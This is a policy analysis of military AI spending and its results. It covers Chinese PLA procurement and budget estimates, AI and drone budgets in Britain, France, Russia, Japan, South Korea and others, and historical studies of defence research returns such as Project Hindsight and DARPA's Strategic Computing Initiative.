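In April 2026 McFaul and Bresnick previewed two more studies in the series, one on the PLA's purchases of large language models and one on its demand for computing power, in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*. Their examples include a request for software that would use a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to command a group of uncrewed vehicles. They warn that public documents cannot support general claims about how far the PLA has adopted AI.

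### The argument over China's whole defence budget

Estimates of China's military AI spending are complicated by a wider dispute over how much the country spends on defence. The official defence budget omits some military research, parts of the space programme and the People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS) and the Pentagon all add such items to the official figure. Fravel, Gilboy and Heginbotham do the same in *Estimating China's Defense Spending* (2024), then adjust for prices.

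| Estimate | Year | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Official budget | 2025 | 246.5 |
| SIPRI | 2025 | 335.5 |
| IISS | 2025 | 341 |
| Pentagon, which adds 32 to 63 per cent to the official figure | 2025 | 325 to 402 |
| Fravel and colleagues, at the market exchange rate | 2024 | 333 |
| Fravel and colleagues, adjusted for prices | 2024 | 471 |
| Highest claims by American analysts and politicians | 2023–24 | about 700 |

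The price adjustment uses purchasing power parity, an exchange rate based on what money buys in each country. In 2017 a dollar traded for about 6.8 yuan, but on average across the whole economy, 4.2 yuan bought as much in China as a dollar did in the United States. Converting at 4.2 instead of 6.8 makes Chinese spending look 1.6 times as large.

Fravel and colleagues object to converting all Chinese military spending into dollars at one rate. An American sergeant earns about $2,730 a month and a Chinese one about 7,300 yuan, which implies a rate of 2.7 yuan to the dollar for military pay. The World Bank's rate for machinery and equipment is 9.3. Equipment is relatively expensive in China because the country imports much of its advanced technology or pays heavily to develop substitutes, so the same spending in yuan converts to fewer dollars. Fravel and colleagues apply separate rates to personnel,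 operations and equipment, and get a total of $471 billion. Using new World Bank data raised the total only to $474 billion. When they count the same categories for both countries, they put Chinese spending at 36 to 38 per cent of American spending.

Research spending is the hardest part to convert because it covers both people and machines. Suppose a Chinese laboratory spends 36 million yuan a year on 100 engineers, or $5 million at 7.2 yuan to the dollar, about the 2024 rate. If an equally skilled American engineer costs $150,000 a year, $5 million pays for only 33, so the market rate makes the Chinese team look a third of its real size. Now suppose the laboratory spends another 36 million yuan on AI processors at world prices, which low Chinese wages do not reduce. To match it, an American laboratory would need $15 million for the people and $5 million for the chips. That is twice the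 Chinese budget at the market rate, compared with three times for the engineers alone. The more an AI project depends on computing power, the less purchasing power parity changes the comparison. Parity also assumes that the engineers are equally productive, and higher American pay may partly reflect skill and experience.

Fravel and colleagues convert the 250.5 billion yuan of defence research missing from China's official budget at the market exchange rate, which gives $34.8 billion. This may well be too low. The research would come to about $60 billion at the economy-wide purchasing power parity rate, or about $93 billion at the rate for military pay. Those figures would raise their estimate of China's total military spending to roughly $496 billion or $529 billion, both well short of $700 billion.

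CSET's $1.6 billion AI estimate is a share of the equipment budget, so the equipment rate would lower it to about $1.1 billion. The economy-wide rate would raise it to about $2.6 billion.

Equipment spending is also what analysts disagree about most. The Long Term Strategy Group, a consultancy in Washington, estimates that China spent $158 billion on military equipment in 2024, about $6 billion more than the Pentagon, according to CBS News. Hindustan Times' *China outspent US on military equipment for third straight year* reports that the group's founder, Jackie Deal, said the study estimated what the United States would pay for comparable systems. Taking 42.4 per cent of the official 2024 budget and converting it at the World Bank's equipment rate gives only about $76 billion. Some of the gap may come from spending outside the official budget, but much of it arises because the methods measure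 different things. Deal's method measures the size of the arsenal China is adding, while the World Bank rate is closer to what China gives up to get it, which matters more for judging what research money has bought.

### Putting the five questions to China's programmes

The PLA describes its modernisation as three overlapping phases. Mechanisation equips units with modern vehicles and weapons, and "informatization" connects them through networks and uses data to guide precision strikes. The third phase, "intelligentization", adds AI and autonomous systems. The term appeared in the 2015 defence white paper, and Xi urged the PLA to speed up the process in a 2017 speech, according to CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks*. The PLA's longest-range goal is to match or surpass the American military by the middle of the century, according to *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial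 Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026). China has therefore had about a decade to pursue intelligentization, probably with a few billion dollars a year, and a decade is short compared with the time carrier aviation took to develop.

The most visible results are uncrewed vehicles. The military parade of September 2025 featured aerial and underwater drones, uncrewed ground vehicles, and autonomous combat aircraft meant to fly beside piloted jets, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China’s army wants to weaponize AI*. The parade showed that these vehicles exist, but revealed little about their software.

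Trials of drone swarms, groups of drones that coordinate their actions, are better evidence. In January 2026 state television reported a test by the National University of Defense Technology in which one soldier controlled more than 200 drones. Software divided the tasks among them and switched them between scouting, decoy and attack roles, according to Asia Society's *PLA Watch 14* (2026). DroneXL (2026) reports that a researcher at the university said the drones could plan their own routes when an opponent jammed their signals, and that the team had tested this under electromagnetic interference. In March state media showed another swarm system, Atlas, in a demonstration that ran from reconnaissance to a precision strike, according to EurAsian Times (2026). Engineers at CETC say that one person can direct 96 of their drones. Foreign Policy Research Institute's *China's Civil-Military Drone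 Fusion* (2026) finds the CETC claim somewhat more credible because Chinese civilian companies make similar claims, but those are also untested and add little support.

All these reports say how many drones flew, but not whether a swarm found more targets or lost fewer drones than the same drones under separate pilots. Reports on software for staff work also lack comparisons. State television reported in August 2026 that the air force had used an AI planning system in a large exercise to choose targets, allocate weapons and set the order of attack for more than 100 tactical units, but it did not compare the system with planning by hand. One of the few published measures is unimpressive. A company that sold the PLA a text-processing system in 2020 advertised translation into Chinese at 80 per cent accuracy, which Fedasiuk and colleagues compared with 80 to 95 per cent for Google Translate.

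Everything so far has happened in tests and exercises, and opponents' responses are also untested. Shortly before the report of the 200-drone test, a PLA unit tried out its countermeasures against several waves of attack drones. The anti-jamming claim needs stronger proof, because jamming by an enemy who adapts is harder to survive than jamming in a test whose conditions the developers choose.

There are still good reasons to think that China has more than a display. Units have published thousands of requests with budgets and deadlines, which are meant to attract suppliers, not to impress foreigners. The swarm work has also moved from components to complete demonstrations. In 2020, PLA units and state research institutes were buying parts for swarms, including collision sensors and communications for groups of drones, and the ground force ordered "drone swarm targets" for $900,000. In 2023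 and 2024 a unit requested control of 80 aircraft, and by 2026 the university was flying more than 200. These were separate projects by different organisations, so they do not prove steady improvement.

Smaller uses of AI are spreading too. The navy has added an algorithm to the frigate Qinzhou to cover blind spots in its air defence, according to Military Times' *Outpaced by the US, China's military places selective bets on artificial intelligence* (2026), which relied on an official Chinese website. Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul, quoted in Hvylya's *China's defense AI experiments move faster than the Pentagon can procure*, wrote in Foreign Affairs that the PLA is "not waiting for AI breakthroughs" and is betting on incremental gains, which fits the small contracts. Commanding large swarms could become a new ability, because it would let a few soldiers attack with hundreds of aircraft. It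 is not yet a breakthrough by the tests of Krepinevich and Hundley, since nobody has shown that it has changed how PLA units fight or made an opponent's skill obsolete.

### Data, chips, officers and trust

In July 2026, researchers from China's People's Armed Police wrote in a Chinese journal that the armed forces' AI models mainly answer questions and generate text, and are well behind foreign language models. They described offensive use in combat as still exploratory. They also found that the forces have too few specialists, and that AI experts hired from industry often lack military knowledge. This account comes from *中 연구진 “중국 군사용 AI, 외국에 비해 성능 크게 떨어져”*, the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo's summary of a South China Morning Post report. The researchers wanted China to build up its offensive AI, which gave them a reason to stress the gap, but their complaint about specialists is specific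 and easy to believe.

The PLA is short of data because it has so little recent operational experience. Fedasiuk and colleagues report that it has struggled to obtain the radar signatures that some target-recognition systems need. According to *Artificial Eyes*, a study by the security company Recorded Future, PLA analysts probably also fear that foreign intelligence services will use AI to plant convincing false content in the open sources they read.

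Access to chips is harder to assess. McFaul and Bresnick found hundreds of requests between 2023 and 2026 for American-designed AI hardware. In May 2025, one laboratory asked for 16 Nvidia H100 processors, whose export to China the United States restricts. Many other requests required Chinese technology. McFaul and Bresnick conclude that tighter American export controls would slow the PLA. The documents show that the PLA wants the chips, and going without them would hinder it, but they do not show how many it received or which projects failed for lack of them.

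The PLA can also work around the chip shortage by using commercial models, since running a trained model takes far fewer chips than training one. Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents and found that military researchers had trained their own systems on the outputs of models from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026). This technique, called distillation, passes on some of a stronger model's ability at a fraction of the cost. If the PLA can keep drawing on civilian models, it may keep making gains even on a modest budget. However, the method depends on the progress of others, and copying a model's answers is much easier than copying a complex weapon.

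Trust may be the hardest obstacle to overcome. Probasco and colleagues report that the PLA wants decision-support tools partly to make up for weaknesses in its officer corps. Inexperienced officers are also less able to notice bad advice from a machine. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched the PLA's official newspaper for articles stating that a human commander must have the final say over AI. These rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025, while articles about AI in general rose from 967 to 2,513. The keyword counts reflect what the leadership approves for print, and Lim does not claim to know what officers privately think.

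Lim argues that Xi's purges and his enthusiasm for AI both come from distrust of his commanders. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced that Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli were under investigation. Lim describes them as the last two men at the top of the PLA with substantial operational experience. Liu had led the Joint Staff Department, which plans operations, and his post was still empty in August.

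## What Russia, Europe, India, Israel and East Asian states spend

Most other military powers publish more about their defence budgets than China does, but their figures for AI are just as hard to compare. Some governments announce a sum for AI alone, and others give one figure for AI and drones together. Russia withholds the details of more than a quarter of its federal budget. The table gives a recent figure for each country or fund where there is one. Dollar amounts are approximate and use 2026 exchange rates.

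| Country or body | Amount | Period | What it includes | Plan or outlay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | No AI figure; 14.9 trillion roubles for all military spending | 2026 | Everything military in the federal budget | Plan |
| United Kingdom | £3.6 billion ($4.8 billion) | April 2026 to March 2030 | "AI and autonomy" within equipment spending | Plan, not binding |
| France | €2 billion ($2.3 billion) | 2024–2030 | Defence AI of all kinds | Plan |
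| Germany | No amount | – | – | – |
| European Union | €7.95 billion ($9.2 billion) | 2021–2027 | The whole European Defence Fund, AI among many fields | Budget ceiling |
| NATO | Over €1 billion ($1.2 billion) | 15 years | The whole NATO Innovation Fund, AI among many fields | Capital promised by members |
| Israel | No amount | – | – | – |
| India | 3 billion rupees ($0.03 billion) | Not stated | One proposed centre for military AI | Reported talks |
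| Japan | ¥100.1 billion ($0.6 billion) | Fiscal 2026 | Uncrewed systems for coastal defence | Budget |
| South Korea | 772.7 billion won ($0.57 billion) | 2027 | AI-based systems, and crewed and uncrewed vehicles working together | Plan |

None of the AI figures is money already spent. The table gives no amount for Germany or Israel because there was no reliable total to compare with the others. The blanks do not mean that either government spends little or publishes nothing. Israel, for example, is a prominent user of AI in war, through software that proposes targets.

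The European Union and NATO rows show the size of whole funds, so both amounts are upper limits on the funds' AI spending, and the real sums must be much smaller. The European Defence Fund pays companies and institutes from several member states to develop military technology together. The NATO Innovation Fund buys stakes in young technology companies.

The evidence for India is the weakest in the table. In April 2026, Business Today's *AI in warfare* reported that Sarvam AI and other Indian start-ups were in advanced talks with the defence ministry about the proposed centre. OpenGov Asia, a news site on government technology, gives an older figure of $12.6 million a year for military AI projects. By June 2026 the government had approved another 5 billion rupees for its Technology Development Fund, according to its Press Information Bureau, but that money is for emerging defence technologies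 in general. India's defence budget for 2026–27 is 7.85 trillion rupees, according to MP-IDSA's *Ministry of Defence 2026–27 Budget Estimates*, so the centre would cost about 0.04 per cent of one year's budget. India almost certainly spends more than that on AI within larger programmes, since Business Today also reported that its forces already use AI in operations.

South Korea's figure is more useful because it covers a single year and comes from the defence ministry. MLex's *South Korean defense ministry to spend 55% more on AI, new tech* (2026) reports that the sum for 2027 is 55.5 per cent higher than for 2026. The 2027 sum is about 1 per cent of the whole defence request, which P and Sankar's *South Korea's defence budget to exceed USD50 billion for first time* puts at 73.27 trillion won. It is harder to tell what is growing, because the ministry gave no full breakdown of AI work in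 its 2026 proposal, according to MLex's *South Korea eyes sharp rise in funding for AI projects* (2025). The proposal did list 340.2 billion won for AI-based teams of crewed and uncrewed vehicles. Despite the overall growth, one project in the category, Hanwha Aerospace's multipurpose uncrewed vehicle, will get only 3 per cent of the money requested for it in 2027, Financial News (2026) reported.

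### How Britain, France and Russia pay for it

From April 2026 Britain's Ministry of Defence aims to spend at least 10 per cent of its equipment budget each year on "novel technologies", which include AI, drones and laser weapons. A fixed share makes it harder for overruns on ships and armoured vehicles to use up the money for newer technology. That is a real risk because the National Audit Office had found a gap of £16.9 billion between the ministry's equipment ambitions and its funding, according to Dods Political Intelligence's *The Defence Investment Plan*.

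However, a department can meet such a target by relabelling what it already buys. In February 2026 the defence minister Luke Pollard told Parliament that the 10 per cent would include a significant number of existing programmes, according to Parallel Parliament's *Defence Equipment* (2026). In May he was still promising a definition of "novel technologies", according to Parallel Parliament's *Defence* (2026). The definition was due in the investment plan, which would also report whether the ministry had met the target.

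*The Defence Investment Plan*, published by the UK Ministry of Defence at the end of June 2026, plans to spend £2.1 billion on novel technologies in 2026/27, or 12 per cent of equipment procurement, rising to £3.2 billion and 16 per cent in 2029/30. The largest category in the first year, at £910 million, is "other". Spending on "AI and autonomy" rises from £380 million in the first year to £1.3 billion in the last, with about 70 per cent of the four-year total falling in the final two years. The ministry describes all these figures as indicative and warns that it may defer or cancel programmes.

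The same plan contains a far smaller figure. Its chapter on AI lists four programmes that together cost £300 million over four years:

- £100 million for Taskforce RAID, a team that works in sprints of six to nine months on problems such as automated planning and drone swarms
- £100 million for Project FRONTIER, which supplies decision-support software, and related work
- £80 million for software to help army commanders make decisions
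- £20 million for analysing data from underwater surveillance

The ministry says that much more AI is embedded in other programmes, including a £1.8 billion network to connect sensors with weapons. That is plausible, but the plan does not list the AI separately from the rest of the network. Britain's innovation agency, UK Defence Innovation, also has its own budget of £400 million a year. The trade association techUK understands that about £200 million of that is already committed, which leaves less for new ideas.

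France's military planning law for 2024 to 2030 provides €2 billion for defence AI, according to an amendment in the French National Assembly. In May 2024 the government set up the Ministerial Agency for Defence AI (AMIAD) to turn experiments into dependable tools for the forces. The agency planned to have 300 staff by 2026, with engineers at Bruz in Brittany and researchers at Palaiseau near Paris, according to slides from AMIAD (2024). The trade publication ActuIA put the agency's budget at €300 million without saying over how many years, so its share of the €2 billion is unclear.

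Legislators can see and change an agency's budget when it has its own line. Another amendment in the French National Assembly proposed moving €10 million to AMIAD from the money for international relations and defence diplomacy. The €2 billion as a whole is less transparent, and covers intelligence, cyber security, maintenance, navigation and imagery. The first amendment proposed reserving €500 million of it for AI for command between 2026 and 2030, on the grounds that nothing was earmarked and that AI for command would lose out to uses for which industry already had mature products.

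The French Parliament's *LOI no 2026-791 du 16 août 2026* (2026) updates the country's planning law, adding €36 billion to defence spending over 2026 to 2030 and calling for AI on all military networks by 2030. Under the law, research on military AI is to use French and European technology. This may protect France if a foreign supplier withdraws a product, but it also rules out some of the strongest models available, including the American ones.

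Russia spreads its military AI research among state programmes, universities and companies. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* lists targets for 2030 that include 130,000 large drones a year, 15,500 new AI graduates a year and one exaflop of computing power, which is a billion billion calculations a second. Russian developers mostly adapt freely downloadable models from Western and Chinese companies, such as Llama and Qwen, rather than train large models from scratch. The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service describes a national project for uncrewed systems that brings together state bodies and private firms. Volunteers also build drones with donated money, and their output does not appear in any budget.

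A change in one Russian programme's funding is weak evidence of a change in total spending. The draft budget for 2026 sharply reduced funding for the national drone project, according to The New Times, a Russian magazine citing the news agency Interfax. The government could have made up the difference from the defence budget or from secret items without outsiders knowing.

### Why the figures cannot simply be ranked

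Russia's military spending is hard to measure, even before isolating AI, because much of the budget is secret and dollar estimates vary with the exchange rate. The draft budget for 2026 set aside 12.93 trillion roubles for defence and a further 12.71 trillion, or 28.8 per cent of all federal spending, for undisclosed items, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Nearly 40% of Russian budget earmarked for military and police* (2025). UNITED24 Media converted the defence item to $129.3 billion, while Online.UA's *War budget. Russia to spend almost $167 billion on army in 2026* put it at $166.8 billion. At the rate Fortune (2026) used in May, it comes to about $181 billion, 40 per cent more than the lowest figure. Adjusting for purchasing power would raise the total further.

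Russia's actual spending also differs from its plans. SIPRI (2026), which counts more items as military, puts planned spending for 2026 at 14.9 trillion roubles, down from about 16 trillion spent in 2025. It expected the government to amend the plan, as it had done twice the year before. According to Fortune, the finance ministry estimated in February that war spending would exceed the budget by at least 2 trillion roubles and perhaps by 4 trillion.

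Japan's drone spending is a poor measure of its AI research because much of it can go to buying aircraft. The ¥100.1 billion in the table, from the Japan Ministry of Defense (2026), is for SHIELD, a plan to defend the coast with large numbers of uncrewed aircraft, boats and submarines. An earlier request for all uncrewed vehicles in the same fiscal year was ¥313 billion, AFP reported on Space War. The largest single drone purchase in the 2026 budget was four American SeaGuardian patrol aircraft for ¥76.5 billion, according to Australian Defence Magazine. For fiscal 2027 the ministry requested 17 more for ¥292.2 billion, according to Shephard Media's *Japan’s FY2027 budget bets on stand-off systems to offset demographic decline*. That is almost three times the SHIELD budget, and Japan could make the purchase without writing any new software.

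Japan's 2027 defence budget request gives priority to AI for command, including a system that would help the joint headquarters select targets. But the defence ministry has not yet set amounts for items that depend on its revised security strategy, according to P and Sankar in *Japan's FY 2027 defence budget request targets AI, unmanned, stand-off capabilities*. These include the items closest to AI, so a ranking based on the published request would reflect Japan's aircraft purchases and miss much of its AI spending.

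Britain and France publish enough to show how the order changes. Britain's £3.6 billion is about twice France's €2 billion, but the British sum covers four years and the French sum seven. The table converts pounds at €1.15 to the pound and compares average annual amounts on three bases. The drone figures are Britain's promise of more than £5 billion for autonomous systems over four years and France's €8.4 billion for drones and loitering munitions, which circle over an area before diving on a target. The French drone figure comes from a ministry statement quoted in *France's LPM 2026 Shift Signals Strategic Drift Away from Eurodrone* (Smith, 2026), and the calculation assumes that it covers all seven years of the planning law.

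| Basis | Britain, per year | France, per year | Who is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each country's main AI figure | €1.03 billion | €0.29 billion | Britain, by 3.6 to 1 |
| Britain's four named AI programmes against France's AI total | €0.09 billion | €0.29 billion | France, by 3.3 to 1 |
| AI programmes plus drones | €1.5 billion | €1.5 billion | Neither |

The top row overstates Britain's spending relative to France's because the British category includes autonomy, which France mostly counts with drones. The middle row overstates France's, because the French total includes AI for intelligence and cyber security that Britain may pay for elsewhere. The last row is the fairest comparison, though some of Britain's AI money may also be in its drone total, and Britain may count its loitering munitions as weapons rather than drones. The two countries probably spend similar amounts on AI and drones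 together, but these documents don't show which spends more on the software.

### What the research statistics leave out

Official statistics on defence research avoid some of these problems because they use common definitions. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, collects government research and development budgets and sorts them by purpose, such as health, energy or defence, so readers can compare the defence share of public research across countries. AI is not one of the purposes, so the defence total includes military work on AI without showing it separately. Civilian grants for research that an army later uses fall under other headings.

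The European Defence Agency, an EU body, collects defence spending figures from member states. It separates research and development from equipment purchases, and within research it identifies early work up to the demonstration of a technology, roughly the American budget codes 6.1 to 6.3. This helps to show whether Europe is investing in new ideas or finishing old designs. But the agency gives no total for AI, and its figures leave out Britain, which is not an EU member.

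National research budgets often don't list AI separately either. France's defence innovation budget for 2026 is €1.4 billion, according to a French Senate report, and covers AI, quantum technology, hypersonic weapons, robotics and space. AI research can account for no more than that total within this budget, though France may buy finished products from other accounts, as the United States does.

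## What earlier defence research money bought

Defence research often takes decades to reach the forces, so Cold War budgets are easier to judge than those of the 2020s. Several groups of researchers have tried to link that older spending to better weapons. The American Strategic Computing Initiative spent about $1 billion on machine intelligence and missed its main targets. American stealth aircraft and precision weapons from the same period helped to win a war, although scholars still argue about how much they contributed.

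### Tracing weapons back to their ideas

In 1965 the Pentagon's research directorate set up Project Hindsight to find out whether its spending on science and technology had paid off. Teams of military and civilian engineers studied 20 recent weapons and other major pieces of equipment, among them the Minuteman and Polaris missiles, the C-141 transport aircraft and two naval mines. For each one they listed the technology its predecessor had lacked. They searched files and questioned hundreds of people to trace that technology back to "events", each a new idea together with the work that first tested it. The teams spent about three months on each system, counted only work done after the Second World War, and documented 710 events.

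*Project Hindsight* (1969), a study by the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, found that an improved weapon typically combined a hundred or more advances, most of them minor on their own. Larger improvements drew on more advances. Moving from the Honest John rocket to the Lance missile, for example, took more new technology than moving from Minuteman I to Minuteman II. If weapons generally improve this way, a reviewer who judged each advance separately would miss a large gain that came from combining many small ones.

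The teams also examined who had paid for the events they identified. Between 1945 and 1963 the Pentagon spent about $10 billion on science and technology, while industry and other federal agencies spent $6 billion to $7 billion. If the armed forces had drawn evenly on all this work, about 40 per cent of their new technology would have come from outside the Pentagon's programmes. Instead, defence money directly paid for more than 85 per cent of the events. The directorate concluded that it could not rely on the rest of the economy to produce what it needed. The evidence is good but not neutral, because most of the investigators worked for the Pentagon and were tracing the history of its projects, which may have made outside contributions harder to see.

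Their findings on timing are more awkward for the directorate. In at least three cases, including Lance and the C-141, developers started work after being wrongly assured that the necessary knowledge already existed. About 41 per cent of the events behind Lance, and 60 per cent of those behind Minuteman II, happened after development had begun. Engineers had extrapolated too optimistically from earlier designs. The naval mines went more smoothly because their developers spread the research over a longer period and began production only after a prototype had worked.

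The most controversial result was that only 9 per cent of the events counted as science, and 0.3 per cent as undirected research, which scientists do to extend knowledge with no weapon in mind. Two of the project's leaders, Chalmers Sherwin and Raymond Isenson, reported these figures in the journal Science in 1967. A rival study called TRACES followed the origins of five civilian innovations, including the video recorder and the contraceptive pill, back as far as the 1850s. About 70 per cent of its events were research with no practical mission, and these peaked 20 to 30 years before the innovation. Much of the disagreement comes from how far back each team looked. The Hindsight investigators found that directed basic research took about nine years to reach a weapon and that some undirected research took 20 or more, so starting in 1945 was bound to miss much of the undirected work.

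Hindsight also seemed to show that research works best when a military user has already defined the problem, as had happened in over 85 per cent of the technological events. Britain's Defence Science Advisory Council's *MOD Science and Technology Spending Level Report* (2013) gives a counterexample. Government scientists at Malvern began work on thermal imaging, which forms pictures from heat, in the late 1950s, despite vigorous opposition from a defence community that saw no clear need for it. By the 1980s Britain led the world in the technology. The council chose this example to support its case for more research money. Still, a study like Hindsight, which works backwards from finished weapons, will mostly find research that somebody wanted.

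Project Hindsight never achieved its last aim of calculating the return on research in military value. More than 80 per cent of the events had found uses in several weapons, so there was no obvious way to divide their cost. The events also reinforced one another, which made their benefit equally hard to divide. In the basic comparison, the investigators measured each weapon against the one it replaced, not against an enemy. The sample consisted of weapons that had reached development and left out failed projects. Lyons, Chait and Long (2006), in *Critical Technology Events in the Development of Selected Army Weapons Systems*, later applied a similar approach to the Abrams tank, the Apache helicopter and portable missiles, which were also successes.

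### Comparing money with equipment

Another approach is to compare total spending with total results, which includes the cost of failures. Trozzo (1971), in *Productivity of Defense RDT&E*, did this for American aircraft and missiles by counting the new types that became ready for service each year. He estimated that by 1970 about $1.5 billion a year would produce one new aircraft a year and $1.8 billion would produce two. The second aircraft would add only $0.3 billion a year, presumably because much of the money paid for engineers and laboratories that any aircraft would need. The cost of a typical new system was also rising. Each year's output depended on spending in that year and the previous three. But Trozzo counted every new aircraft as one unit, whatever it could do, and did not claim to measure military strength.

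In *The Effect of Defence R&D on Military Equipment Quality*, Middleton, Bowns and colleagues (2006) used published information to rate the military equipment of ten countries from 1971 to 2005, and compared the ratings with each country's defence research spending back to 1951. They concluded that the countries "got what they paid for". Equipment quality rose with research spending, and the link was strongest with spending 10 to 25 years earlier.

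This lag is consistent with Trozzo's three years. Trozzo measured how long money took to produce a new type of aircraft, while Middleton and colleagues rated the equipment a country owned, which changes slowly because forces keep tanks and ships for decades. If the longer lag applied to military AI, research paid for in 2026 would have its main effect on equipment between 2036 and 2051. Software can reach users faster than ships can, so the real delay may be much shorter.

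Work sponsored by Britain's defence ministry, apparently an earlier version of the same model covering 11 countries, found that each extra pound bought much less quality as spending rose. As an invented example, if every doubling of research spending added ten points of quality, a country going from $32 billion to $64 billion would gain no more than one going from $1 billion to $2 billion, despite spending 32 times as much extra money. A small power could then stay fairly close to a large one, and the large one would find any further lead very expensive. The invented curve is smooth, however, and does not allow for sudden breakthroughs.

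Mark Welland, then chief scientific adviser to Britain's Ministry of Defence, expressed the relationship as a lead in years, writing in Chemistry World that research put Britain about 12 years ahead of a competitor that bought its equipment off the shelf. The ministry had reasons to like the result, because its research budget had fallen by 30 per cent in real terms between 1994–95 and 2001–02, while the overall defence budget fell by 4.5 per cent. The ministry's *Maximising Benefit from Defence Research* (2006) also cites the correlation, giving the period as 5 to 30 years. If the model is right, the cuts of the 1990s would have held down the quality of British equipment from about 2005 into the 2020s.

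A correlation across ten countries does not establish causation. Rich countries that spend heavily on research also tend to buy more equipment and replace it sooner. Research budgets change slowly, so spending 12 years ago looks much like spending 18 years ago, which makes the effects of different lags hard to distinguish. Experts who rate equipment may also give high marks to expensive, technically advanced designs, which would build part of the correlation into the scores.

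The study's score measures equipment quality, which leaves out how many weapons a force has, whether its crews can use them, and what the enemy does. Hartley, who co-wrote the study, said in *Defence R&D Spending* (2011) that there was no measure of what defence produces. He added that research had raised the unit cost of equipment, so a country may end up with better weapons but fewer of them. The evidence for civilian benefits is firmer. Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2025), in *The intellectual spoils of war?*, found that a 10 per cent rise in government-financed research led private firms to increase their own by 5 to 6 per cent, and that productivity rose as a result. The same study found effects in other countries, so a country's opponents may share in the benefits of its defence research.

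### Does it matter how the money is handed out?

Unlike the studies so far, which treat all research money alike, *Opening up military innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2021) tested whether the form of the contest makes a difference. The US Air Force gives small firms research contracts through the Small Business Innovation Research programme. In a conventional contest, the Air Force specifies what it wants, which can be as narrow as one component. From 2018 it also held open contests, in which a firm could propose anything it thought the Air Force might use. Officials were worried that the usual suppliers had lost touch with commercial technology. In 2019 the Pentagon's research chief wrote that the defence industrial base was "showing signs of age" (quoted in a column on the work by Howell and Wong).

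Evaluators pick the better firms, so comparing all winners with all losers would be misleading. The researchers instead used the evaluators' scores to compare firms just above and just below the funding cutoff, a method called regression discontinuity design. If a contest funds every proposal that scores 80 or more, a firm with 81 and a firm with 79 are probably very similar, so a later difference between them is probably due to the award.

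Firms that narrowly won open contests later did more commercial innovation than firms that narrowly lost, and the armed forces were more likely to adopt their technology. Conventional awards had no such effect. They mainly made winners more likely to win further awards from the same programme, which suggests that some firms had come to rely on research contracts. Open contests attracted different firms, often younger ones, but this did not explain the whole difference.

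This is the strongest evidence of cause and effect among these studies, but it addresses the narrowest question. The awards were small, and the follow-up covered only a few years. The researchers counted a later military contract as adoption, which shows that someone in the armed forces wanted the product but not that it worked in combat. Results for small firms near the cut-off also do not show how to develop something like a submarine. However, they suggest that two programmes with equal budgets can produce very different amounts of useful technology, which helps explain why spending totals are such poor predictors of results.

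### The Strategic Computing Initiative

In October 1983 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, published a plan to create machine intelligence and put it to military use. Japan had recently started a national project to build intelligent computers, and American officials feared losing their lead. DARPA proposed to spend $600 million over the first five years. By 1993 spending had reached about $1 billion, according to *Strategic Computing* (2002), a history by Alex Roland and Philip Shiman.

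The plan had three layers. The bottom layer was better chips and computers with many processors, which would supply speed. In the middle layer, researchers would use that speed to improve machine vision, speech recognition and expert systems, which are programs that apply large numbers of if-then rules taken from human specialists. The top layer was three applications, one for each of the main services, which were supposed to draw on the lower layers and set targets for them.

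| Application | Promise | Result | Successors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous land vehicle, for the Army | A scout vehicle that would drive itself over long distances, on roads and across country | It followed a kilometre of road at about 3 km/h in 1985, went faster in later road tests, and crossed some 600 metres of rough ground at about 3 km/h in 1987 | Self-driving vans at Carnegie Mellon University |
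| Pilot's Associate, for the Air Force | A set of expert systems to help a lone fighter pilot to plan, watch for threats and handle faults | It worked in simulators but never flew in a fighter | An Army version that flew in an Apache helicopter in the late 1990s |
| Battle management, for the Navy | Software to help fleet commanders assess events and choose a response | Planning tools ran at the Pacific Fleet's headquarters from the mid-1980s | Later military planning software |

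The land vehicle carried a video camera and a laser scanner. Software picked out the road largely by its colour, estimated where the edges were, planned a path between them and steered along it. Each step worked in good conditions. But a shadow, a change in the sunlight or mud on the tarmac could make the road look like the verge, and the computers of the time were too slow to check many alternatives. DARPA's planners knew that vision would need computers hundreds of times faster than those they had, and assumed that the bottom layer of the plan would supply them in time.

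The programme did supply fast machines, but they arrived late and were hard to program, so the companies building the applications often used ordinary commercial equipment instead. Roland and Shiman see this failure to connect the hardware with the applications as central. The expert systems were also limited because their rules covered only situations that somebody had anticipated. The computer scientists Severo Ornstein and Brian Smith and the anthropologist Lucy Suchman had warned of this in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 1984, arguing that battle is exactly where unforeseen situations arise. The officials who had designed the programme left in the mid-1980s, and Jacob Schwartz, who took over DARPA's computing office in 1987, doubted the prospects of AI and cut its funding. DARPA soon gave up the land vehicle as a military project.

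Some of these difficulties resemble those in Project Hindsight, where developers also began work before the necessary knowledge existed. The Lance engineers filled the gaps in their knowledge during development because they faced many modest problems. The land vehicle depended on general-purpose vision, a very large problem that nobody solved for decades.

The underlying technologies did better than the applications. DARPA funded early parallel computers, including the Connection Machine, and advances in speech recognition at Carnegie Mellon. By the early 1990s the agency had shifted its focus to high-performance computing, which was more useful to scientists than to soldiers. Carnegie Mellon continued the driving research, and by 1995 one of its vans had steered itself for about 98 per cent of a journey across the United States, while people worked the pedals.

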